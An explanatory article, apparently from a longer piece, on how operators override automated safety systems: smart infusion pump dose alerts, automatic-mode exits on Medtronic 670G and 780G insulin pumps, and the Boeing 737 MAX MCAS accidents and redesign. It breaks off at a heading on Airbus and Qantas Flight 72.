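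Some dose limits clearly fit the Cincinnati unit's patients poorly. Morphine often triggered alerts at doses just 20% above the soft limit. In one month a single patient accounted for 75% of all alerts, including 412 of 523 for the sedative midazolam and all 415 for the painkiller hydromorphone. Such clusters mostly involved patients at the end of life, whose doses staff had raised far above the normal range. The pumps had no way to adjust the limits for one patient, so they kept warning about doses staff had chosen deliberately.

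The override rate rose from 71% in 2014 to 76% in 2016, which Melton and colleagues saw as a possible sign of fatigue. But a change in the mix of alerts could account for the whole rise, even if nurses responded to each kind of alert exactly as before. Over the same period, soft-maximum alerts, which nurses overrode 79% of the time, grew from 40% of the total to 77%, while the share of soft-minimum alerts, which they overrode 65% of the time, shrank. Applying those two average rates to each year's mix gives 70% for 2014 and 76% for 2016.

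Both explanations can be true at once, since poorly fitting limits produce the repeated alerts that people learn to ignore. The patient with 415 hydromorphone alerts was at particular risk if one of them was for a real error.

Override rates for doses that exceed the limit by different amounts would help to tell the explanations apart. Nurses who read the alerts should override a 20% excess much more often than a tenfold one, whereas nurses who dismiss them by habit would override both at similar rates. Of the further data that would help, these rates are the easiest to get, because pump logs already contain the programmed dose and the limit.

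Knowing which nurse responded to each alert would also help distinguish a wrong limit from alert fatigue. If a limit is wrong for a drug, most nurses will override it from the first alert, whereas fatigue should make a nurse's override rate climb with the number of alerts that nurse has recently seen. Melton and colleagues list log fields that identify the patient and the pump but none that identifies the nurse, and they recommend studying alert burden for individual caregivers.

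Response times are harder to interpret. A nurse who confirms an alert in half a second probably hasn't read it, but may have expected it. In the journal version of the UTMB study, *Integration of smart infusion pumps with electronic medical records*, Afaq (2026) reports that nurses resolved soft-limit alerts 46% faster when the electronic record had filled in the dose. They may have had less to check, or trusted the dose because a computer supplied it.

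Comparing the programmed dose with the doctor's order would settle many cases. If the two match, the nurse made no typing error, and the order itself is outside the library's limits. A pharmacist or doctor then has to review the patient's notes to decide whether the order or the limit is right. Reviewing every override this way is manageable when overrides are rare. *Making drug delivery in the ICU safer* describes one intensive care unit with only seven overrides of the upper limit in 18,000 infusions. Two were for the diuretic furosemide, in patients who needed the higher dose. A hospital with thousands of overrides a month would have to review a random sample.

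### What happened when hospitals changed the system

*Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) covers five hospitals that added hard upper limits for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It compares 19,377 pump entries from before the change with 46,303 from after it.

| | Before hard limits | After hard limits |
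|---|---|---|
| Entries that triggered an alert | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Alerts that were effective | 23.0% | 37.3% |
| Average excess over the soft limit | 188% | 95% |

Per 1,000 entries, effective alerts rose from about 11 to 15 and ineffective ones fell from about 36 to 25. Some of this improvement may come from how the outcomes were measured. If an alert counts as effective when the nurse changes the dose, hard-limit alerts will nearly always count, because the nurse can't confirm the entry. The average excess would also fall, because hard limits block the largest doses. Neither figure shows how many of the blocked doses were mistakes. The study also compared two periods at the same hospitals, so anything else that changed between the periods could have contributed.

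Staff at one children's hospital ran more than half of infusions without the pumps' drug library. *Optimizing the Use of Dose Error Reduction Software on Intravenous Infusion Pumps* (Hughes, Cole and colleagues, 2024) describes eight rounds of changes there over 25 months, including library updates, staff education and reports of each unit's library use. Library use rose from 46% to 78%. Alerts fell from 15.9 per 100 infusions to 6.4 after the first round and eventually to 3.9. Updating the library produced the largest gain in use and the largest drop in alerts, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary of the paper.

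Alerts fell even though library use rose, which made more infusions subject to the limits. If the hospital had only pressed nurses to use the old library, alerts would probably have increased. But this was an improvement project without a comparison group, and the rounds overlapped too much in purpose to assign each an exact share of the fall. Alerts may have fallen because the new limits fitted practice better, or because they were wide enough to let errors through.

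Hospitals can test dose limits against known errors without putting patients at risk. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how a neonatal unit did this before its new drug library went live. Researchers programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, with correct rates, with rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high, and with the rates of different drugs swapped. They based these 226 test cases on errors that staff had reported. Such a test can show whether a tenfold error would trigger an alert, which an override rate can't.

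The main change at UTMB was linking the pumps to the electronic record, which could then send the ordered dose to the pump for the nurse to confirm, a process called auto-programming. After the change, hard-limit alerts fell by 50%, soft-limit alerts by 30% and rate-change alerts by 38%. For drugs that qualified for auto-programming, nurses got 3,118 soft-limit alerts per 10,000 infusions when they programmed by hand, compared with 985 with auto-programming. Nurses still programmed nearly half of infusions by hand, and those may have included more urgent or unusual cases, so auto-programming may not account for the whole difference.

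The estimated override rate at UTMB barely changed, even though overrides per infusion fell by about a third and good catches per infusion fell by about half. Afaq and colleagues suggest that nurses had less to correct, which is plausible because a dose that comes straight from the order can't contain a typing error. A manager who tracked only the override rate would have missed this improvement, and the drop in good catches, viewed alone, would have looked like a decline in safety.

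### Should a limit be hard?

The argument for hard limits is strongest for very large errors. Nurses override most soft alerts, so these alerts protect poorly against a misplaced decimal point. In Cincinnati, hard limits stopped 160 entries, some of them many times the maximum dose of drugs such as fentanyl, insulin and morphine. Causes included decimal errors, confusion between two drugs running at once, and attempts to give a single large dose through the setting for a continuous infusion. The researchers reviewed 20 of these hard stops and found that 15 were true discrepancies. The other 5 may have come from nurses who set a high rate to fill the tubing, which took an hour at the normal rate.

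In a study funded by the pump maker BD, Sutherland and colleagues give the largest estimate of benefit. Two English hospital organisations recorded 6,067 hard-maximum events in a year. About 77% were less than twice the limit, and the researchers excluded these as rounding, small discrepancies or appropriate increases. Pharmacists rated the other 1,415 and judged 110 capable of causing permanent disability or death. The researchers concluded that the software may have prevented severe harm or death in as many as 110 patients. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that nobody would have noticed the error before the next expected check of the pump, and that the nurse did not go on to give the same dose in basic mode.

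Critics of hard limits can cite the same 77%, because most of the blocked entries were probably harmless and each one made a nurse stop and find another way to treat the patient. The frequency of blocks varies widely between hospitals. The Cincinnati unit had one hard-maximum event for every 2,300 infusion starts, and the English hospitals had one for every 56 infusions that used the library. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,589 hard-limit blocks and 35,738 administration records in five units in Bogotá, or about one block for every six records. Three drugs, noradrenaline, midazolam and fentanyl, accounted for 76% of the blocks.

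These units treat different patients, and 40% of the entries in the Cincinnati library had no hard maximum. But nurses in one place are very unlikely to mistype doses hundreds of times as often as nurses in another, so much of the difference must come from where each hospital sets its limits and for which drugs.

A limit that blocks a common practice can still be correct, though. In the English data, 64 infusions of the epilepsy drug phenytoin triggered a "severe" event, and 32 of these were attempts to give 1,000 mg over 5 minutes. The library required 20 minutes, in line with international guidelines, so the local practice needed to change.

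The more serious objection is that hard limits lead nurses to use basic mode, where the pump can't catch later dosing errors. Bypassing the drug library is certainly common. In the English hospitals, staff ran 42% of all infusions without it. At UCSF, a San Francisco medical centre, one type of pump had a library compliance rate of only 19.5% over three months, compared with ISMP's target of more than 95%.

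However, nurses often bypass the drug library for reasons other than hard limits. Nurses in Cincinnati used basic mode partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they gave. The English pumps could hold only 100 drugs per profile, so some drugs had no entry. *Intravenous smart pump drug library compliance*, a study of 44 hospitals, found that library use varied with the type of pump and was higher where the library had more profiles. In Souza and colleagues' benchmark, institutions with more hard-limit alerts used the library about as much as the others (correlation −0.02). The correlation with alerts of all kinds was −0.24, which is weak but in the direction the critics would expect.

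Averages for whole institutions could still hide individual nurses who leave the library after a hard stop. The evidence so far supports hard limits set well beyond any dose a patient might need, with soft limits for the range where clinical judgement varies. A hospital can check whether a particular hard limit pushes people out of the library by counting in its own logs how often a switch to basic mode soon follows a hard stop. Afaq and colleagues identified infusions at UTMB in which the switch came within 15 minutes of a hard stop, but excluded them from the analysis.

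## Automated insulin pumps: exits from automatic mode

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it by injection or pump. Too little insulin keeps their glucose high, which damages organs over the years, and too much can make it fall dangerously low within hours. An automated insulin pump sets part of the dose itself, whereas a hospital infusion pump delivers the dose a nurse enters. The person wearing the insulin pump is both its operator and the patient.

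The first automated insulin pump on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 28 September 2016 for people aged 14 and over, according to the FDA's *MiniMed 780G System* (2025). Clinics can download the pump's records and count how often it left automatic mode. The pump itself started most of these exits, although they look like overrides.

### How the pump controls glucose

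The 670G's automatic mode, which Medtronic calls Auto Mode, is a feedback loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and every five minutes an algorithm recalculates the flow of basal insulin, the background supply the body needs even between meals, using a glucose setpoint of 120 mg/dL. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes the algorithm as a PID controller, the type that runs most process-plant loops. Insulin keeps working for hours after delivery, so a plain PID controller could keep adding more before earlier doses had taken full effect. The user guide for Medtronic's later 780G describes a version with "insulin feedback", which allows for insulin still active in the body.

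The 670G is a "hybrid" system because users still do part of the work. Medtronic's *About Auto Mode* explains that users enter the carbohydrates in each meal so the pump can calculate a bolus, a single larger dose. They also have to prick a finger and enter a blood glucose reading to calibrate the sensor at least every 12 hours, and preferably three or four times a day. The pump may request more readings in between.

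Users can raise the glucose setpoint to 150 mg/dL for exercise. A count of switches to manual mode would miss this change, just as it would miss a setpoint change in an industrial plant.

### What ends Auto Mode

For many problems, the pump first switches to Safe Basal, a constant insulin rate based on past delivery, not on current sensor readings. The user then has 90 minutes to resolve the problem, often by entering a blood glucose reading, before the pump switches to manual mode. Most of the conditions below come from Medtronic's *Safe Basal* and *Exiting Auto Mode*. The high-glucose thresholds come from the trial *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*.

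| Condition | Who or what starts the exit |
|---|---|
| User turns Auto Mode off in the menu | User |
| User suspends the pump | User |
| Minimum delivery for 2.5 hours, then 90 minutes of Safe Basal | Pump |
| Maximum delivery for 4 hours, then 90 minutes of Safe Basal | Pump |
| Sensor may be reading too low, then 90 minutes of Safe Basal | Pump |
| Fingerstick reading differs from the sensor's by 35% or more, then 90 minutes of Safe Basal | Pump |
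| No sensor data for more than 5 minutes, then 90 minutes of Safe Basal | Pump |
| Sensor glucose above 300 mg/dL for 1 hour, or above 250 mg/dL for 3 hours | Pump |
| Blocked insulin flow | Pump |

The two delivery limits make sense because a controller that has been at its minimum or maximum for hours cannot adjust delivery any further in that direction. Desborough and Miller counted plant loops stuck at a limit as open for the same reason.

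An exit that the pump starts is closer to a handover request than to an override, but the user often plays a part. If they sleep through a request for a reading or choose to ignore it, the pump goes into manual mode, and the log may give the delivery limit as the cause. Conversely, the sensor can be the reason for an exit that the user starts. Children's Minnesota's *Up close and personal* (2018), one user's account of the 670G, recommends switching to manual for 30 to 60 minutes to escape a "loop" of repeated calibration requests.

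Medtronic counts Safe Basal as part of Auto Mode, although the loop is open during Safe Basal. Time in Auto Mode may therefore overstate how long sensor readings controlled the dose, as with the plant loops that are only nominally automatic.

### Who starts the exits

Data presented at a conference in 2020 covered two weeks of pump records from each of 58 people who had used the 670G for three months. They averaged about four exits a week and spent 85% of the time in Auto Mode. Of all exits, 16.8% had no recorded cause. Among the rest, sensor problems caused 39%, high glucose 23%, the user's decision 16%, and the delivery limits 13%.

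Users started at least about 13% of all exits (16% of the 83% that were explained), and 30% if they also started every unexplained one. Counting all exits as overrides would give four overrides a week, when the true number was between about 0.5 and 1.2. Someone who made this mistake would probably also conclude that users distrusted the dosing, and might have engineers work on the algorithm when the most common known cause was the sensor.

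The sample is small, with around 460 exits, and excludes anyone who stopped using the pump in the first three months. But the insulin trial had similar results. Of its 1,194 exits, users started 15% by turning Auto Mode off or suspending the pump. High glucose caused 30%, the delivery limits caused 28%, and the remaining 27% had no identified cause. The trial's breakdown has no category for sensor problems, so they may have caused some of the unidentified exits.

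### Giving up on Auto Mode

A user's final override is to turn Auto Mode off for good, after which the pump has no further exits to log. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* enrolled 84 patients who started on the 670G between May 2017 and May 2018, and obtained follow-up data on 79, aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using Auto Mode by three months and 34% by six. At nine months 28 people had stopped, and at twelve months 26 (33%) had, so a few people seem to have gone back to it.

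Sixteen of those 26 gave sensor problems as the reason. Three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low blood glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports. Only the fear of low blood glucose suggests possible distrust of the controller's dosing.

Younger users stopped at a similar rate, though somewhat later. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports on 92 children and young adults, of whom 10 stopped within three months and 28 within six. Of those 28, 21 also stopped wearing the sensor, and Cari Berget, one of the researchers, suggested that sensor use may limit success with the pump. Average time in Auto Mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% at six months. If that average counts people who stopped as zero, the 64 who continued were in Auto Mode about 74% of the time, and the people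 who stopped could account for the whole decline.

At Boston Children's Hospital, 16 of 83 young patients stopped using the automated system within months, according to the Endocrine Society. Their main complaints were too many calibrations and being forced out of Auto Mode. Exits that patients did not choose thus contributed to their decision to stop, which was itself an override.

The exit rate can also look better because people abandon Auto Mode. Suppose 70 users average two exits a week and another 30 average eight, so the overall rate is 3.8. If the 30 stop using Auto Mode, the rate among the remaining users is 2, even though the pump hasn't changed. Manufacturers that report exits should also report how many people stopped using Auto Mode altogether.

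*One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reports no dropouts among its 670G users and 85.6% of time in Auto Mode after a year. The patients went through a selection and training process that began with seven days of using the sensor alone, and the study couldn't separate the effect of the training from that of choosing suitable patients. For clinics without such a programme, *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* suggests using exits and time in automatic mode from the first one to three months to find people who are struggling. The exit log seems better suited to this than to judging the algorithm.

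### Does more automatic time improve glucose control?

In the one-year study, more time in Auto Mode correlated with better HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months, at every visit. Duffus, Al Ta'ani and colleagues (2020), in *Increased proportion of time in hybrid closed-loop "Auto Mode"*, found a similar association in adolescents and young adults. Another common measure is time in range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A study of 276 users of the 670G, reported by the limbic, suggested that people need to spend 70% of their time in automatic mode to reach 70% time in range.

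The pump's design produces some of this correlation. Prolonged high glucose ends Auto Mode, so people with poor control spend less time in it. Returning can take a while, since Medtronic's *Returning to Auto Mode* lists good sensor values and a new blood glucose reading among the conditions. If someone has two high-glucose exits a week and takes eight hours to return from each, their time in Auto Mode falls by almost 10 percentage points. In that case, poor control caused the low usage, at least at first.

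People who wear the sensor constantly and enter every meal would probably also do better than others in manual mode. In the study of 276 users, people aged 60 and over spent 85% of the time in automatic mode and 74% with their glucose in range, compared with 71% and 61% for those under 18. Older adults may simply have more regular routines.

The trial that led to the 670G's approval doesn't settle whether automatic control helps, because it compared 124 people with their own earlier results and had no control group. Better evidence comes from a six-month randomised trial of a different system, described in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues, 2022). Time in range rose from 61% to 71% among people who got automated delivery, a significant improvement over the control group. So automatic control helps, but it's still unclear how much a person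 who keeps leaving Auto Mode would gain from an extra hour in it.

### What changed with the 780G

Medtronic changed the exit conditions in the 670G's successor, the MiniMed 780G, to reduce the burden on users. Medtronic's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* lists the conditions for leaving SmartGuard, the 780G's automatic mode. The pump exits if the user turns the mode off, if the sensor is off or disconnected, if the user suspends all insulin for four hours, or if the pump has gone four hours without using sensor readings to set the basal rate. High glucose no longer causes an exit. Instead, three hours above 250 mg/dL triggers an alert that the user can't disable.

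The sensors also became less work for users. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, a European review, says the 780G could work with either the older Guardian 3 sensor, which needs calibration every 12 hours, or the Guardian 4, which needs none. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, an updated algorithm works only with the Guardian 4 and the newer Simplera Sync. MiniMed now lists a third compatible sensor, the Instinct.

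Da Silva and colleagues analysed data that 4,120 users of the 780G in nine countries uploaded between August 2020 and March 2021.

| | 670G | 780G |
|---|---|---|
| Time without sensor-based dosing before an exit | 90 minutes | 4 hours |
| Glucose above 250 mg/dL for 3 hours | Exit | Alert |
| Exits per week | About 4 | 0.9 |
| Exits per week started by the user | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Time in automatic mode | 85% | 94% |

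The comparison is rough because the 670G results in the table come from the 58 people in the conference data. But most of the fall in exits must have been in those that the pump started. Users of the 780G turned automatic mode off about as often as 670G users did by the lower estimate, so a count of true overrides might have shown no change between the two pumps.

Some of the fall in exits follows from the new rules. High glucose caused about 19% of all exits in the conference data and 30% in the insulin trial. Turning that exit into an alert would remove those entries from the log even if users' glucose stayed as high. Two hours without sensor data would usually end automatic mode on a 670G but not on a 780G, although neither pump could adjust its dosing to sensor readings during that time.

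Fewer fingersticks probably explain little of the improvement, since these users still did 3.4 a day, about as many as Medtronic recommended for calibrating the 670G. The 780G made a larger change by also delivering correction doses every five minutes, which helps when someone underestimates a meal or forgets the bolus for it. Users spent an average of 76.2% of the time in range, compared with 72.0% in an earlier group of 14,899 people on the 670G. Keeping people in automatic mode for longer doesn't appear to have worsened their glucose control.

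The pump can now override some of the user's commands as well. According to MiniMed's *SmartGuard™ technology*, a feature called Safe Meal Bolus checks each meal dose and slightly reduces it if it could cause low glucose in the next four hours. Exit counts don't include these reductions.

Da Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for Medtronic, followed users for only 54 days on average and had no data on how many quit. These limitations matter because many 670G users left between three and six months. *Glycemic Control, Basal/Bolus Distribution, BMI and Meal Management in Children and Adolescents*, a smaller study with encouraging results, followed 83 young users of the 780G for six months. None dropped out, and they were in automatic mode 95.7% of the time at three months and 92.9% at six.

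Results vary more elsewhere. In *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients*, users had 1.0 exits a week, almost the same as in the nine-country data, but spent only 85% of the time in automatic mode. As with mode changes in a plant, the number of exits doesn't measure how long users stay out of automatic mode. These users also wore their sensors only 86% of the time.

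Most users of other makers' pumps also seem to keep using them. In 2026, *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reported that 4 of 80 children and adolescents stopped using a tubeless pump within six months and went back to injections, mainly because they had difficulty accepting the device.

Researchers can count the people who stop using an automated system only if they stay in touch with them. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed people using Loop, an open-source system. In the first six months, 77 of them (14%) stopped sending data. Fifteen confirmed that they had stopped using Loop. The other 62 may also have stopped, or may have kept using it without uploading data.

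## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots against an automatic trim system

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down several times while the crew tried to counter it. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the trim motor and landed safely.

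### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

A 737's control column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. The elevators sit behind the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface that also pivots. Pilots "trim" the aircraft by setting the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the column. An electric motor turns the stabiliser, and both the pilots, using thumb switches, and the automatic systems can run the motor. Either of two cutout switches can disconnect the motor, and the pilots then have to turn a trim wheel by hand. The stabiliser's position appears on a scale of about 17 units, each equal to one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down.

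The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review, FAA (2020), they made the column feel lighter than regulations allow in some manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, the angle of attack, becomes too large. MCAS was meant to restore the feel by trimming nose-down at high angles of attack. The Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), describes how the original version worked:

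1. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps up. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors, and which one it used alternated from flight to flight.
2. Above a threshold, it ran the motor nose-down at about 0.27 units per second. One command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 units at low speed, or 0.6 at high speed.
3. A pilot who pressed the thumb switch stopped the movement and could reverse it.
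4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS issued another command, starting from wherever the stabiliser then was.

Because of the fourth step, the 2.5-unit limit applied to each command, not to the total. If MCAS removes 2.5 units each time and the pilot restores 1.5, the stabiliser loses one unit per cycle. Starting from a normal setting of 5, it is at 2 after three cycles, and the fourth command drives it to full nose-down.

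Boeing had also removed an older override. On a 737, pulling the column back normally blocks nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this block whenever MCAS was active. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

### What the crew of Flight 043 wrote down

On 28 October, after several days of faulty airspeed and altitude readings, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read 21° too high. On Flight 043 to Jakarta that night, it set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The shaker ran for the whole 96-minute flight. The captain compared the instruments, found that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer.

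Once the flaps were up, the aircraft began to dive. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, pointed this out, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain disconnected the trim motor with the cutout switches. A few minutes later he reconnected it, but the nose-down trim came back almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again. Plant engineers test a suspect control loop the same way, by checking whether the trouble stops in manual and returns in automatic. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

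By the time they landed, they knew which system was causing the problem and how to stop it, but little of this information reached anyone who could use it.

| Record | What it contained | Who used it before Flight 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance log | Airspeed and altitude disagreements; a warning light for the system that sets column feel | Engineers in Jakarta |
| Company safety report | The disagreements, plus trim "running to the wrong direction" | Nobody in the safety department, which acknowledged it about two hours after the crash |
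| Cutout switches | Nothing, because the crew returned them to normal after landing | Nobody |
| Flight data recorder | The trim commands, the pilots' responses and the resulting movements | Nobody |

The captain left the stick shaker out of the log because he thought the airspeed problem had caused it. He also left out the runaway trim, the cutout and the hand trimming. KNKT found that the entry broke the rules on reporting defects, and attributed the omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were connected.

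To address the reported symptoms, the engineers flushed the lines that feed the left airspeed and altitude instruments, cleaned a connector on the column-feel computer and ran tests, which the aircraft passed. They released it at 2:30 in the morning. The fault-finding procedures for airspeed and altitude disagreements didn't call for checking the angle-of-attack values. An alert called AOA DISAGREE would have led to a procedure that did, but the MAX's software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional gauge. About 20% of airlines had bought the gauge, and Lion Air was not one of them.

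The cockpit voice recorder captured no discussion of the log by the crew of Flight 610. If they had read it, they would have expected unreliable airspeed, and they did try to follow the checklist for that. The log entry listed some of the aircraft's symptoms but left out what the previous crew did and what happened as a result, which a useful entry needs. One more line, "trim ran nose-down by itself, cutout stopped it", would have given the next crew the fault and the remedy or, more likely, kept the aircraft on the ground.

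### Twenty-six commands on Flight 610

The stick shaker started as Flight 610 lifted off at about 6:20. When the flaps came up two minutes later, the automatic trim system, MCAS, pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, though nothing suggests he knew this. The flaps stayed out for about two and a half minutes, then went back up without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed.

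KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots between then and the end of the recording. Adding up the timings in its account of the flight shows that the last minute was very different.

| | Captain flying, about 5½ minutes | First officer flying, last minute |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic nose-down commands | 21 | 5 |
| Total nose-down trim by MCAS | About 96 seconds | About 24 seconds |
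| Total nose-up trim by pilots | About 125 seconds | About 10 seconds |
| Stabiliser position at the end | 5.4 units | Near zero |

The captain trimmed for longer than MCAS did because his switch moved the stabiliser more slowly. Early on, MCAS moved the trim 1.5 units nose-down in six seconds, and he needed eight seconds to reverse it. He was keeping up, but a new MCAS command arrived about every 15 seconds.

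The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning that the aircraft needed constant nose-up trim. It was the second time in a night that someone who had learned to override the automatic trim handed over the aircraft without explaining how. The first officer, who had been busy with the airspeed checklist, trimmed in short bursts and pulled on the column. His pull eventually reached 103 pounds, compared with the 75 that regulations allow for in a short two-handed pull, but it wasn't enough to hold the nose up.

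A computer could have used the captain's inputs to estimate the odds of a fault. Suppose pilots reverse 90% of wrong nose-down commands and 10% of correct ones. One reversal then multiplies the odds of a fault by nine, and three in a row multiply them by 729. The second figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because a pilot who has misread the situation will make the same mistake each time. But there were 21 commands in a row, and the right-hand sensor read 21° lower than the left throughout.

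MCAS used none of this information. It did not count reversals, and when a pilot released the trim switch, it reset and treated the next high angle-of-attack reading as a new event. KNKT traces this behaviour to an assumption that pilots would always trim the aircraft fully back to neutral. MCAS also did not compare the two angle-of-attack sensors. The flight data recorder stored the whole exchange, but only for people on the ground to use afterwards.

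A rule that switched MCAS off after the pilots had reversed its trim twice would have stopped the two from trimming against each other within half a minute. Such a rule could also let a confused pilot override a correct intervention. That would be a serious objection for ground-collision avoidance in fighters, but it is less serious for MCAS, which was there to adjust how the control column felt.

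### Pilots as a safeguard on paper

In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would override a false activation by recognising the movement, holding the nose up with the column and trimming away the force. Following FAA guidance, it allowed them three seconds to respond. The cutout switches were also available, but Boeing reasoned that pilots would not need them.

On that basis Boeing classed a false activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. KNKT explains that a major failure may have a probability of up to one in 100,000, which a single sensor could meet. A "hazardous" failure, the next level up, must have a probability below one in 10 million, which generally requires two sensors. The assumption that pilots would respond correctly therefore helped to justify using only one sensor.

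The pilots responded quickly, but mostly with the control column. When MCAS first activated on Flight 610, the captain pulled back in under two seconds but used the trim switch only after MCAS had run for ten seconds. At the second activation, he took eight seconds to trim. The crew of Flight 043 needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was wrong. Both crews were also dealing with a stall warning and conflicting instruments caused by the same bad sensor. Boeing's simulator tests had left these out. The tests moved the stabiliser by 0.6 units, never by 2.5, and did not include repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one.

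In a December 2018 simulator test, investigators and Boeing found that the control column became too heavy to move after two MCAS activations that nobody countered (South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*). An international review panel later concluded that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete, integrated function during certification (AVweb's *Review Panel*).

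### Why the cutout did not save Flight 302

The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. In November 2018 the FAA had ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for runaway trim, which included the cutout switches. Regulators elsewhere, including Ethiopia's, did the same, but pilots got written instructions and no formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

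Shortly after takeoff, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5° while the right was 15.3°. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thinks a bird most likely broke off the sensor's vane. When MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew countered with the thumb switches and then used the cutout, but they could not trim by hand.

The cutout stops MCAS, but it also disconnects the thumb switches and leaves the stabiliser in its current position. If that is well nose-down, the pilots have to hold the column back while one of them winds the wheel. Pulling the column puts an aerodynamic load on the tail that resists the winding. The load grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so going from 250 to 340 knots, the aircraft's normal maximum, increases it by about 85%. AIN (2022) reported that the NTSB criticised the crew for failing to disconnect the automatic throttle and reduce power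 when the overspeed warning sounded. Slowing down would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the stick shaker was warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, and pilots usually respond to a stall warning by keeping their speed up.

KNKT's summary of the early Ethiopian findings lists four automatic nose-down commands but only three movements of the stabiliser, which is consistent with one command coming while the motor was disconnected. Electric trim moved the stabiliser again near the end of the flight, so the motor must have been reconnected by then. The crew may have reconnected it because they could not trim the aircraft with the wheel. They used the motor to add a little nose-up trim, but MCAS used the same motor and pushed the nose down a last time.

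To use the cutout successfully, a crew had to trim back to neutral with the thumb switch, then disconnect the motor in the five seconds before MCAS started again. Disconnecting it too early would leave them with only the manual wheel to correct the trim, and waiting too long would allow another nose-down command. The override was always available, but the conditions for using it got worse with every cycle the crew spent working out what was happening.

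Investigators still disagree about how much blame the crew deserves. Ethiopia's final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), blamed repeated MCAS commands for putting the aircraft into an "unrecoverable" dive, as quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. According to Flightradar24, it wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its pilots, and French investigators also criticized the report.

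The NTSB is probably right that recovery was possible at some point, since the crew of Flight 043 recovered from a similar fault. But that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, and it was the only one of the three crews to succeed. Although three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, they are enough to reject the assumption that trained pilots would reliably respond in time.

### The redesign

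The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. It required that safe flight not depend on how promptly the crew carries out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. The FAA describes three changes to MCAS.

The software now compares the two sensors and ignores their readings if they differ by more than 5.5°. The difference was 21° on Flight 610 and about 59° on Flight 302, so this check would have kept MCAS from activating on either flight. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, a disagreement switches off both MCAS and the related speed-trim function, neither of which is needed to fly the aircraft.

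MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Pressing the trim switch no longer resets it, and it cannot activate again until the angle has come back down.

Lastly, MCAS stops moving the stabiliser while the elevators still have enough travel for the pilots to control pitch. Boeing describes this as a limit "that can be overridden with the control column". A pilot who only pulls back on the column, as all the crews did at first, can now keep control.

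The second and third changes matter if the first one fails. If both sensors were wrong by the same amount, their readings would match and MCAS could still activate, but only once, and pilots could overcome it with the control column. Boeing also added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and stops erroneous trim commands, and it made the AOA DISAGREE alert standard. Concerns about Flight 302 led the FAA to require tests of the trim wheel, including measurements of how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up.

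MCAS still doesn't learn anything from being overridden. With one limited activation per event, it has much less need to.

### Airbus limits and Qantas Flight 72

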